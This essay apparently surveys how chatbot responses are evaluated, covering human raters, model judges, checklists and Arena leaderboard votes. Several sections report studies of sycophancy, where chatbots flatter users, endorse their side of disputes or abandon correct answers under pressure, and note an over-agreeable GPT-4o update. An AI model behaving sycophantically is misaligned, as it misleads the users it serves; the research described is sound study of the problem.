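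The yes-or-no questions may also have affected overall scores. One group of workers marked errors and scored quality, while another only gave scores. The first group's scores were more closely related to the errors it had marked, and Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors had primed these workers. But even without priming, people's error marks should match their own scores better than they match someone else's.

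### When people like being agreed with

Later experiments have focused on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. These experiments resemble the example of the user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, except that most involve personal disputes rather than facts.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured whether a response explicitly affirmed what the user had done, which is a descriptive question. They applied this measure to responses to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where the community had decided that they were. Eleven chatbots affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The normative judgment comes from the Reddit community's verdict, because affirming someone is a fault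 only if they don't deserve it.

In one experiment from a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On 7-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 1.0 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about 0.5 points higher for quality.

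People also choose sycophantic chatbots after trying others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with 33% in an even split. The people who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many of them may have known that they were choosing it for reasons other than its advice, and a vote that records only the winner would not show this.

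Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their hidden instructions. On a factual test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. They rated the accuracy-first version lower for respect than the most sycophantic one, at an average of 3.66 out of 5 compared with 4.47, and were less satisfied with it.

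This doesn't show that people prefer errors, because the policy questions had no right answers. Naveed and Fain also point out that they didn't separate agreement from tone, so people may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed. A more worrying result for developers is that ratings of the uninstructed and the most sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly, although one was about seven times as accurate as the other under pressure. A developer couldn't have detected that gap from the ratings.

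### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Emotional support is a harder case because agreement is sometimes what a person needs. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, generated nearly 9,000 responses to Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. GPT-5.6 wrote the responses either with no special instructions or in the role of a close friend or therapist. The researchers measured three kinds of behaviour. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way of seeing the situation, and endorsing agrees with the person's account of who is to blame or why something happened. Each kind combined three narrower behaviours. Raters said whether each of these was present and, if so, scored its strength from 1 to 4. The researchers asked model raters only for "what the reply does, not whether it was the right thing to say".

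Two model raters scored the full set. By their scores, the friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the default, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Ordinary people hardly distinguished between the versions on helpfulness. On a scale from 0 to 4, 94 adults gave the default an average of 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78.

Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in evaluations based on preference. But the friend version scored only 0.31 standard deviations above the therapist version on endorsing. If helpfulness scores had a standard deviation of about one point and rose and fell exactly with endorsing, the two versions would differ by about 0.3 points, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference under 0.5 as equivalent. People may also have liked the friend's endorsing and the therapist's reframing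 about equally. They were also reading responses to somebody else's troubles, so these weren't the preferences of users seeking help.

The same adults also looked for the specific behaviours. Two raters with clinical training had independently judged 60 of the 90 responses, so the researchers could check how often a majority of the untrained adults spotted a behaviour that both experts had marked. The kappas in the table are weighted and measure the experts' agreement on strength. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

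| Behaviour | Experts' kappa (95% interval) | Spotted when present | Reported when absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 (0.58–0.90) | 86% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Reframing | 0.69 (0.39–0.85) | 67% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 (0.04–0.64) | 60% | 14% | 1.3 |

The untrained adults missed 40% of the endorsements, but the equal values of d′ suggest that they could tell endorsing from its absence about as well as they could the other behaviours, and were just less willing to answer yes. A different threshold is easier to fix than an inability to recognise endorsing, for example by showing raters borderline cases that count. The 60% they caught is also imprecise, since it represents 18 out of 30 cases. However, individuals' scores for endorsing agreed very poorly, so the majority vote makes the untrained raters look better than any one of them would.

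The experts agreed only weakly with one another about endorsing, and the interval for their agreement reaches almost to zero. The wording of the scale may be partly responsible. Raters were supposed to score strength only after deciding that the behaviour was present, yet the lowest strength for agreeing with the user's interpretation was labelled "No endorsement", and its example merely repeats the user's view as the user's own. If the experts followed the scale literally, some of the endorsements that ordinary people "missed" were of the kind labelled "No endorsement". The definition also refers to a responder who "blindly agrees", which criticises the behaviour as well as describing it.

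### Do users know what helps them?

One view is that preference is the better guide because users know their own situation. Someone complaining about a colleague knows what the colleague did, while an expert reads only a few paragraphs from one side. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be right for a person who has been treated unfairly. Users also want different things. In accounts collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users said that constant validation made its feedback meaningless, while others valued the validation as a form of therapy. A fixed rule against validation would ignore the second group.

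It is also uncertain whether people who liked agreement were worse off. Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of their four versions, and found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, no outsider had judged the participants' conflicts, so some participants who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct.

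The best reply is that knowing the situation doesn't make someone a good judge of the advice. Users can say whether they felt understood, but they can't compare the conversation with the one they would have had with a franker chatbot. In other experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people imagined themselves in disputes where the Reddit community had found them at fault. Sycophantic responses made these people feel more in the right by 1.6 to 2.1 points on a 7-point scale, a larger effect than in the live conversations.

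The opposing view is that specified behaviours are the better guide because users overlook errors. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners debugging machine-learning code did poorly with a highly sycophantic chatbot, and most said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy. Training a chatbot on what such users like would not remove the errors they miss and could reward agreement, as happened when thumbs-up data helped make an update to GPT-4o too agreeable.

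However, raters can miss an error even when the question specifies it, as the crowdworkers did with most of the false facts. Somebody also has to choose which behaviours to ask about and decide when they count as faults, and that person can be wrong about what users need. If every endorsement counted as a fault, for example, a response would be marked down for telling a bullied employee that the bullying was wrong.

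The case for specified questions is much stronger for errors that raters have the time and knowledge to check. A user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no private information that would make it true. The user's answer is better evidence of whether comfort was welcome than an expert's guess. Endorsement falls between the two, because the user may be the only person who knows whether the colleague was unfair, but an outsider can more easily notice that the chatbot could not have known. Both Cheng and colleagues and Naveed and Fain asked for opinions right after the live conversations. Asking the same people a month later, when they knew how the advice had turned out, would be a fairer test of whether users know what helps them.

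## When the rater is a language model

Language models can rate responses far more cheaply than people can, so developers give them much of this work. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that rating the 19,500 comparisons in its benchmark cost less than $7 with an inexpensive model and would cost about $82,000 with people. Developers ask models the same kinds of questions they ask people, and the format affects models' answers at least as much as it affects people's.

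### Three procedures

To get a comparison, the developer shows the model the user's message and two responses, and tells it to answer A, B or "tie". The developer then swaps the responses and asks again. If the model picks the same response both times, the developer can use the result. If it answers A both times, it has picked whichever response came first, and developers often record a tie.

In the second procedure, the model sees one response and answers yes or no, or gives a score. Researchers who can see the probability of each possible score often average the scores, weighted by probability, so a model that is 60% likely to say 5 and 40% likely to say 6 gives a 5.4. The order of the answer options can matter here too. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM tool that has the model judge a single response twice, with the options in a different order, and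 warns the developer if the verdict changes.

In the third procedure, the model answers a checklist of questions, and a formula combines its answers into a score. Most studies of the second procedure used scores, so they provide only indirect evidence about single yes-or-no questions.

### What happens when the responses swap places

*Are We on the Right Way* tested 13 models on 650 questions, each with six responses. The responses came from six models of very different ability in the easy version and from a single model in the hard version. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the two responses in a pair swapped places, including changes between a winner and a tie.

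| Rater | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

In the last row, a different student judged each order, so the figure shows how often two people disagreed, while the other rows show how often one model gave different answers for the two orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25.0% is lower than the students' 33.2%, but a model can repeat a mistake in both orders. The models' figures also include random variation in their answers.

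The researchers then counted how many of the 30 judgements per question (15 pairs in two orders) would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard pairs, the average was 4.08. An average of 3.75 pairs per question got different verdicts in the two orders, and each of those pairs needs at least one change. Cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) therefore added only about 0.3 of the 4.08 changes, compared with about 1.5 of 6.5 for the students.

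A model's verdict changed with the order of the responses 16% less often when it first wrote criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair. The researchers infer that models otherwise shift their criteria depending on which two responses they see.

Order effects can also make comparisons nearly useless. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, found that two of their four models picked the conversation shown first about 90% of the time. If each pair is shown in both orders, such a model can be right at most about 60% of the time.

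### When a model's scores contradict its choices

*Are We on the Right Way* also had the models score each response alone, twice, and averaged the two scores. A model was consistent on a pair if the response with the higher average also won the comparison. GPT-5 Chat was consistent on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 68.5% and 32.5%.

Noise alone can't explain the low hard-pair figures, because even unrelated scores and choices would match half the time if both formats always produced a winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro is unlikely to prefer the responses it scores lower, so many of the mismatches are probably ties in one format, as they were for Bansal and colleagues' crowdworkers. If half of the hard pairs had equal scores and counted as mismatches, the 32.5% consistency would mean 65% on the other half.

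The student data covers only comparisons, so it provides no human baseline for these contradictions. The closest human figure comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, whose scores and choices matched in 60% of cases.

When two responses get the same score but one wins the comparison, either the scores or the comparison could be wrong. *Are We on the Right Way* argues that the scores are at fault because models have no stable scale for quality. Another experiment suggests that comparisons may show differences that don't exist.

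### Tone that should not matter

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs. They produced responses that followed every rule, then rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any. Four models judged how well the responses followed the rules, either by scoring each one from 1 to 7 or by choosing between the two versions. The right answer was a tie, since both versions followed all the rules.

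In a second test, on responses from MT-Bench, the researchers recorded which response each model preferred. They then rewrote the losing response in the same three ways, keeping its facts, and counted how often it now won.

| Model rater | Ties on equal responses, scores | Ties on equal responses, choices | Verdict flipped, scores | Verdict flipped, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
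| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Overall, the rewriting flipped about 35% of choices and 9% of score-based verdicts. The much larger models did no better than the small ones.

The flips are weaker evidence than the ties. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the responses to be more assertive, and it may also have made clumsy ones from older chatbots clearer. The experiment had no neutral rewrites to show how many verdicts would flip without the added assertiveness. The scores may also look steadier than they were. Probability-weighted averages would almost never be identical, so Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded them before counting ties, which would hide small shifts.

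A scale that barely responds to anything will also barely respond to distractions. Tripathi and colleagues tested for this by making the worse response break one, two or three of the formatting rules and then making it sound assertive. When comparing the two responses directly, the two larger models often chose the assertive rule-breaker, especially when it had broken only one or two rules, but they still gave it a lower score. The scores were therefore sensitive to the quality that the models were supposed to judge, at least when that quality was easy to check.

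Scores did less well on general quality. In a further test, the researchers rewrote responses from the three lowest-ranked of six chatbots in an assertive tone to see whether the chatbots would move up a leaderboard. They rose sharply when the ranking came from choices and much less when it came from scores. Although harder to manipulate, the ranking from scores was plainly wrong. It put GPT-4 in the bottom three, below Alpaca-13B, a far weaker model.

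### Where comparing does better

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats on two sets of response pairs that people had already judged. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench and the misleading ones from LLMBar, where one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often each model agreed with the human label.

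| Model rater | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, choices | Misleading pairs, scores | Misleading pairs, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

In every row, choices did better than scores on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with scores on both sets.

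The two halves of the table aren't quite comparable, because Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores on the ordinary pairs and probability-weighted scores on the misleading ones. Whole numbers often tie, and a tie counts as an error whenever people named a winner. These ties may account for some of the advantage of pairwise comparison on ordinary pairs.

On misleading pairs, the gap between the formats shrank from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, or about six verdicts on 319 pairs. Newer models may therefore have little trouble with these pairs in either format, although Tripathi and colleagues did not find that larger models improved in this way.

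Jeong and colleagues read the explanations models gave for 100 wrong choices and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the response the model went on to pick. Not all of these choices were clearly wrong, though. When the task was to write a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence, the model picked "Spinach It To Win" over a headline that called spinach a new brain food, and many readers would make the same choice.

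Since the models could detect the flaws, the researchers had them assess each response separately in writing before comparing the two. On misleading pairs, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same accuracy as with scores. On ordinary pairs, it lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed on either kind of pair.

Züfle and colleagues tested the formats on much longer material, recorded conversations of at least 25 minutes between strangers. The strangers had afterwards reported how well the conversation went. Models either scored each conversation from 0 to 10 or chose the more successful of two. On pairs of one very successful and one unsuccessful conversation, Qwen3.5-27B got 90.3% right with scores and 91.0% with choices. On more typical pairs, it got 62.8% with scores and 64.8% with choices. Picking the longer transcript was right for 83.2%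 of the first kind of pair and 61.3% of the typical pairs. Choosing was not clearly better than scoring for this model, and it was much worse for the two models that nearly always picked the first conversation.

The researchers then collected 200 phone-style conversations in which people booked or changed flights with a human agent or one of four AI systems. When human raters compared how well the agents handled the task, they agreed with one another on 84.2% of comparisons. The best model rater matched the human majority on 64.7%, slightly less than a rule of always picking the shorter conversation (65.0%). All the models tested as raters were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

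Züfle and colleagues also adjusted for some models rating more strictly than others. They had each model score 32 conversations with known human ratings, then shifted and stretched its scores to match the human average and spread. On the flight conversations, this reduced the average distance between different models' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. The adjustment makes scores from different models easier to compare, but it can't make a model better at telling good conversations from bad ones, because the order of its scores stays the same.

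### Do models say yes to everything?

If models lean toward yes or toward no regardless of the question, every checklist score will be off. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on classification tasks with legal texts, including 3,394 questions in English. One version of each question offered two options, such as whether a clause was "valid" or "void". The others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid. The table, calculated from Braun's counts, shows how often each model rejected the first option.

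| Model | Chose "void" over "valid" | No to "Is it valid?" | No to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

"Valid" and "void" stand for whichever two options the task used. A consistent model would have the same number across its row, but none of the models did.

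Braun concludes that in English, models tend to answer "no", whatever that answer means. The results for the plain yes-or-no question and the "agree" question support this, but those for the "disagree" question don't. Braun reports that noes to the "disagree" question rose for all but one model, but the baseline for that comparison is how often the model had chosen "void". A no to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" means "valid". Compared with how often each model had chosen "valid", noes fell for all five, by 31% to 85%.

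Yes-saying pushes the combined rate of yes answers to two opposite questions above 100%. For "agree" and "disagree", the combined rate was between 120% and 130% for four of the models and 98% for GPT-4o, so four of the five were yes-sayers by that test. But it seems safer to conclude that these models became more likely to reject a statement when asked only whether they agreed or only whether they disagreed, especially the latter. The two-option version may not be a neutral baseline either, since its options always appeared in the same order.

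Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Some of the extra "no" answers were correct. When the question changed from two options to yes or no, Mistral Small's correct "no" answers rose by 181% and its wrong ones by 49%. All the texts were legal documents, so the size of these shifts may differ for chatbot responses. A developer can check for such shifts by asking a model both versions of a question about responses with known faults.

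### Building and scoring a checklist

To make a checklist, a person or a model turns the user's request into yes-or-no questions. CheckEval, from 2024, uses questions that people wrote for judging summaries. It breaks a broad quality such as fluency into small questions, and the score is the share answered yes. In TICK, also from 2024, a language model writes two to eight questions for each prompt.

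*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version. A model is given the user's request, but no responses, and lists the qualities that matter. It then writes three to seven questions for each quality, worded so that yes is always good. A model rater answers each question with yes, no or "not applicable" and must quote the part of the response that supports its answer. Ordinary software checks anything countable, such as word limits. The share of yes answers, excluding "not applicable", is converted to a score from 1 (none) to 5 (all).

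Ji and colleagues weight all questions equally, but a developer may want some to count for more. For example, one response to the user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia warmly congratulates the user and describes three museums, while the other corrects the mistake and recommends one museum.

| Question | Weight | Response that agrees | Response that corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say that the capital is Canberra? | 6 | no | yes |
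| Does it name at least two museums? | 2 | yes | no |
| Does it describe what each museum offers? | 2 | yes | no |
| Does it say which museum to see first? | 1 | no | yes |
| Is the tone warm? | 1 | yes | no |
| Total | 12 | 5 (42%) | 7 (58%) |

The correcting response wins. With equal weights it would lose, two yeses to three. If the first weight were 4, the two responses would tie, and below 4 the response that agrees would win. Nothing in the responses shows whether the weight should be 3 or 6, so whoever sets it decides which response wins.

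Heavy weights also let a single mistake change the score a lot. A rater who overlooks the sentence about Canberra cuts the second response's score from 58% to 8%, while misjudging its tone would change the score by only eight points.

### Do checklists help models agree with people?

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models with and without checklists. The models compared 885 pairs of responses and scored 250 single responses from 1 to 5. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, one based on TICK's instructions. When given a checklist, the models answered its questions and then gave their own overall verdict. The experiment therefore tests whether answering a checklist improves the verdict, not whether the total of the checklist answers can replace it.

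For comparisons, six of the eight models did worst with no checklist, and three did best with TICK's instructions. The researchers also tried using checklists only where a model had given inconsistent verdicts over ten attempts. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type, whereas chance alone would produce two or three.

For single scores, the same approach made no significant difference in any of the 48 cases. No way of writing checklists was consistently best, and for half of the models the basic checklist was the worst option tried. There may have been little to gain, because the target was the average rating from three experts, whose ratings had a reported correlation of only 0.35 on the easier prompts and 0.52 on the harder ones.

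Furuhashi and colleagues then removed questions one at a time to see which ones moved a small model's scores towards human ratings and which moved them away. In checklists that had lowered agreement with people, about 40% of the questions seemed to move scores away from human ratings. But the researchers read a sample of these questions and judged over 85% to be reasonable, and most of those matched criteria that people had written.

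They take this as a sign that human ratings are inconsistent. That may be so, and it would fit Hosking and colleagues' finding that some errors have little effect on overall scores. But removing any one question had only a small effect. If those effects were random, close to half of the questions would look harmful, so 40% is weak evidence that any particular question was harmful.

### Agreement on individual checklist questions

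Ji and colleagues provide the most current figures, from a study of what happens when a user tells a chatbot to answer as an expert, such as a cardiologist or data scientist. Three people and a model rater, Qwen3.5-397B, answered the same checklist questions about 100 pairs of responses. Kappa between the model and each person was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 between people, so the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. The physicians judging HealthBench criteria reached only about 0.36, although those were medical questions.

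Averages hide large differences between qualities:

| What the questions were about | Kappa between the model and each person |
|---|---|
| Reflecting the assigned role's perspective | 0.77 to 0.83 |
| Depth of expertise | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Complete, usable procedures | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Unsupported facts, names or figures | 0.49 to 0.63 |
| Suitable tone and genre | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Consistent style over the conversation | 0.06 to 0.51 |

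A yes-or-no question can still be a matter of taste, and raters who disagree about what makes a tone suitable will disagree just as much on a yes-or-no question about it. The first row is more encouraging, since whether a response sounds like a cardiologist also seems a matter of taste. Ji and colleagues suggest that the assigned role gave raters something definite to check against.

Agreement between one model and three people doesn't guarantee that another model would give the same result. Four models answered the same checklists about the same 200 pairs. Assigning a role raised the scores for complete procedures by 0.49 to 0.63 points with all four models. It raised the scores for the chatbot's consistency from turn to turn by about 0.1 points with Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered them by 0.4 or more with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. A developer who had used only one of these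 models would not have seen the disagreement.

### Do checklist totals match preferences?

Ji and colleagues also asked a model rater to choose between the responses with and without a role. The rater compared each pair in both orders, one quality at a time, with the same checklist questions as a guide. Some of these results can be compared with the checklist scores, and such comparisons of the two formats are rare for recent chatbots.

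| Chatbot and quality | Checklist score without role | Checklist score with role | Comparisons won with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, expertise | 3.24 | 4.20 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, consistency | 4.07 | 4.45 | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, correctness | 4.00 | 4.08 | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, expertise | 1.99 | 2.04 | 65.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, no unsupported facts | 4.73 | 4.74 | 30.1% |

The two formats agree in the first row and disagree in the others. Ties could explain some of the disagreement. If the researchers counted ties as comparisons that the role didn't win, the role could win only 30.1% of comparisons and still lose no more often than it won. Ties can't explain the fourth row, where the role won almost two thirds of comparisons but made no significant difference to the checklist score.

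The comparisons may have picked up real differences that the checklists missed. Responses from Llama 3.3 passed only about a quarter of the questions on expertise, so one response could be clearly better than another and still fail the same questions. Responses from Qwen3.5-35B passed about 93% of the questions on unsupported facts, so those questions could show little difference between responses. Alternatively, the model rater may have rewarded something irrelevant when it saw both responses, as in Tripathi and colleagues' experiments. Having people judge a few hundred of these pairs would help determine which explanation is right.

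Checklists can favour longer responses too. Assigning a role made responses longer, and a longer response has more chances to satisfy each question. Across the Qwen chatbots, roles raised the checklist score for expertise by 0.97 points overall but by only 0.46 among pairs of similar length. For procedures, the gain fell from 0.69 to 0.23. Some of the extra length was presumably useful, so the smaller figures may understate the gains.

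### What nobody thought to ask

A checklist can't penalise a fault that its author didn't foresee. In the Sydney example, a response that named Melbourne as the capital would get the same "no" on the first question as one that never mentioned the capital. The first response's warm congratulations reinforce the user's mistake, but they don't lower its score any further and even help it on tone. A rater comparing whole responses might notice both problems, though the experiments with assertive writing give some reason to doubt this.

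Dropping questions that don't apply creates another problem. If the checklist included "Is the correction tactful?", the question wouldn't apply to the response that never corrects the user, so only the response that tried to correct them could lose marks.

Writing the questions after reading some responses would catch more of these faults. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier findings that people revise their criteria as they see what models produce, because good criteria are hard to define without knowing the range of possible responses. But the questions may then fit only the responses somebody happened to read. Trying the finished checklist on a second batch, kept unread until then, would show whether it works on new responses.

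In the IBM study, 15 practitioners used both formats to judge summaries, emails and answers to questions. They preferred judging responses one at a time when they wanted clarity and control over individual verdicts, and comparing them when the criterion was subjective or hard to define. This fits the agreement figures, where yes-or-no questions worked worst for tone and style. But these preferences show only which format the practitioners liked using. A model may be no more reliable when it chooses between two responses for tone than when it answers a yes-or-no question about the tone of one.

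## Votes and thumbs from users of deployed systems

Ordinary users also rate chatbots, mostly by voting for one of two responses or giving a single response a thumbs up or down. Unlike raters in experiments, they write their own prompts, get no training and decide whether to rate a response.

### How a vote on Arena becomes a score

Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known public leaderboard. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed chatbots and votes for one. The site then reveals the names and picks two new chatbots for the next prompt. Votes count towards the ranking only if the visitor casts them before seeing the names. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* analysed votes on chatbots with web search, where people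 had four options: A is better, B is better, a tie between two good responses, or a tie between two bad ones.

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. It reports the scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a chatbot with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time and one with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of winning. Because the model uses only differences in quality, a "both bad" vote can't lower both chatbots' scores, however Arena codes it.

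Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a limit on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and a filter for prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its name, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025, the site has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-chatbot conversations into comparisons, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. Visitors who don't want to choose can skip, and Arena discards the skips, so only votes for A or B remain. If people skip when they see little difference, this has the same effect as dropping ties, which can widen the gaps between win rates. The prompts were also longer and harder than the usual ones, and more of them concerned coding.

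These new votes had two biases. People favoured the response on the left, and they favoured chatbots from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its scoring model so that the biases no longer affect the scores. Shuffling the two responses wouldn't remove the second bias. A user who has spent ten messages with one company's chatbot may find a similar style less jarring.

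### Length, formatting and false claims

Arena uses the same method to adjust for style. In a simplified form with length alone, the model becomes

log odds of choosing B = qB − qA + b × (length of B − length of A)

where b is estimated from the votes. The scores then predict which chatbot would win if both responses were equally long. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the leaderboard, introduced adjustments for length and for the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third.

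The adjustment doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If good chatbots write longer responses because they include more useful information, the length term lowers their scores too much. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena stopped adjusting its search leaderboard by default because style affected search votes differently.

In 2026 Arena tried to measure errors directly. It split responses from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons into more than 2 million factual claims, and had search agents estimate the probability that each was true. In the text comparisons, chatbots made about five checkable claims per response, of which 87% were true. That is roughly two false claims for every three responses.

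Chatbots with higher preference scores were only slightly more factual, and most of the top ones dropped in the ranking when Arena gave factuality more weight. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%. Arena's findings fit the experiments in which raters failed to notice false facts, but a weak correlation between chatbots' overall scores doesn't show how individual voters treat errors. A chatbot may win votes for its tone even if every voter counts the mistakes they notice against it. A more informative measure would be how often people voted for the more accurate of the two responses, after allowing for length.

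The factuality score averages the probability that each claim is true, so a response with one true claim scores higher than a response with nine true claims and one false claim. It also weights all claims equally, so a wrong museum opening time counts as much as a wrong capital city. Combining the score with votes guards against rewarding chatbots that stay accurate by saying almost nothing.

Voters seem to reward correctness when they can see it. In *Computer Agent Arena*, people watched AI agents carry out tasks on a computer and cast 2,201 votes, which depended mainly on whether the agent had done the task correctly. It is much easier to notice that a file didn't reach the right Slack channel than that a date in a paragraph of history is false.

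### Choosing the best of many private tests

The most serious public criticism of Arena comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that a few companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

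The highest of many scores usually reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest of the 27 will on average be about 22 points too high. By picking that score, a company could raise its apparent win rate by about three percentage points without improving anything.

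Arena replied that the boost is small and temporary, at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible. Arena also objected that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread between versions. As new votes come in after release, the effect of luck fades and the score falls back to its true level.

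Private testing also lets a company release whichever version voters like most. If the versions really differ, that one will keep winning as new votes come in. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the publicly released version separately. Whether this tuning improves a chatbot depends on whether votes reward the right qualities, which can't be determined by collecting more votes.

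Singh and colleagues also argued that companies with more votes have more data to train on. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test uses a model rater rather than human votes. The result shows that training on Arena's prompts helps with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how many points that training would add on the leaderboard.

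Arena has adopted some of the proposed reforms. It lists retired models publicly, and since September 2025 it has marked a score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release. But its April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for permanent publication of every result. Publishing every result would let readers work out how much luck contributed to a score, as in the calculation above.

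### What a thumb means, and what a missing one means

Users may click thumbs-up because a response was correct, because it was funny or to thank the chatbot. A missing click is even harder to interpret, since the user may have been satisfied, bored, interrupted or unaware of the buttons. A user who disliked the response may also have rephrased the request instead of clicking thumbs-down.

Reliable public figures on who clicks, and how often, are scarce. OpenAI's two accounts of its GPT-4o update, described below, give no click rates. Without them, a developer can mistake a change in who clicks for a change in satisfaction. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users are satisfied, 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 4% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 responses, 90 get a thumbs-up and 40 a thumbs-down, so 69% of the thumbs are positive. Now suppose a warmer version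 satisfies the same share of users but makes the satisfied ones twice as likely to click. It gets 180 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down, which raises the positive share to 82%.

Counting every missing click as a no wouldn't help, because the share of responses with a thumbs-up would double, from 0.9% to 1.8%, with no change in satisfaction. Counting only thumbs-down would avoid the problem in this example, but not if the warmer tone also made dissatisfied users reluctant to complain.

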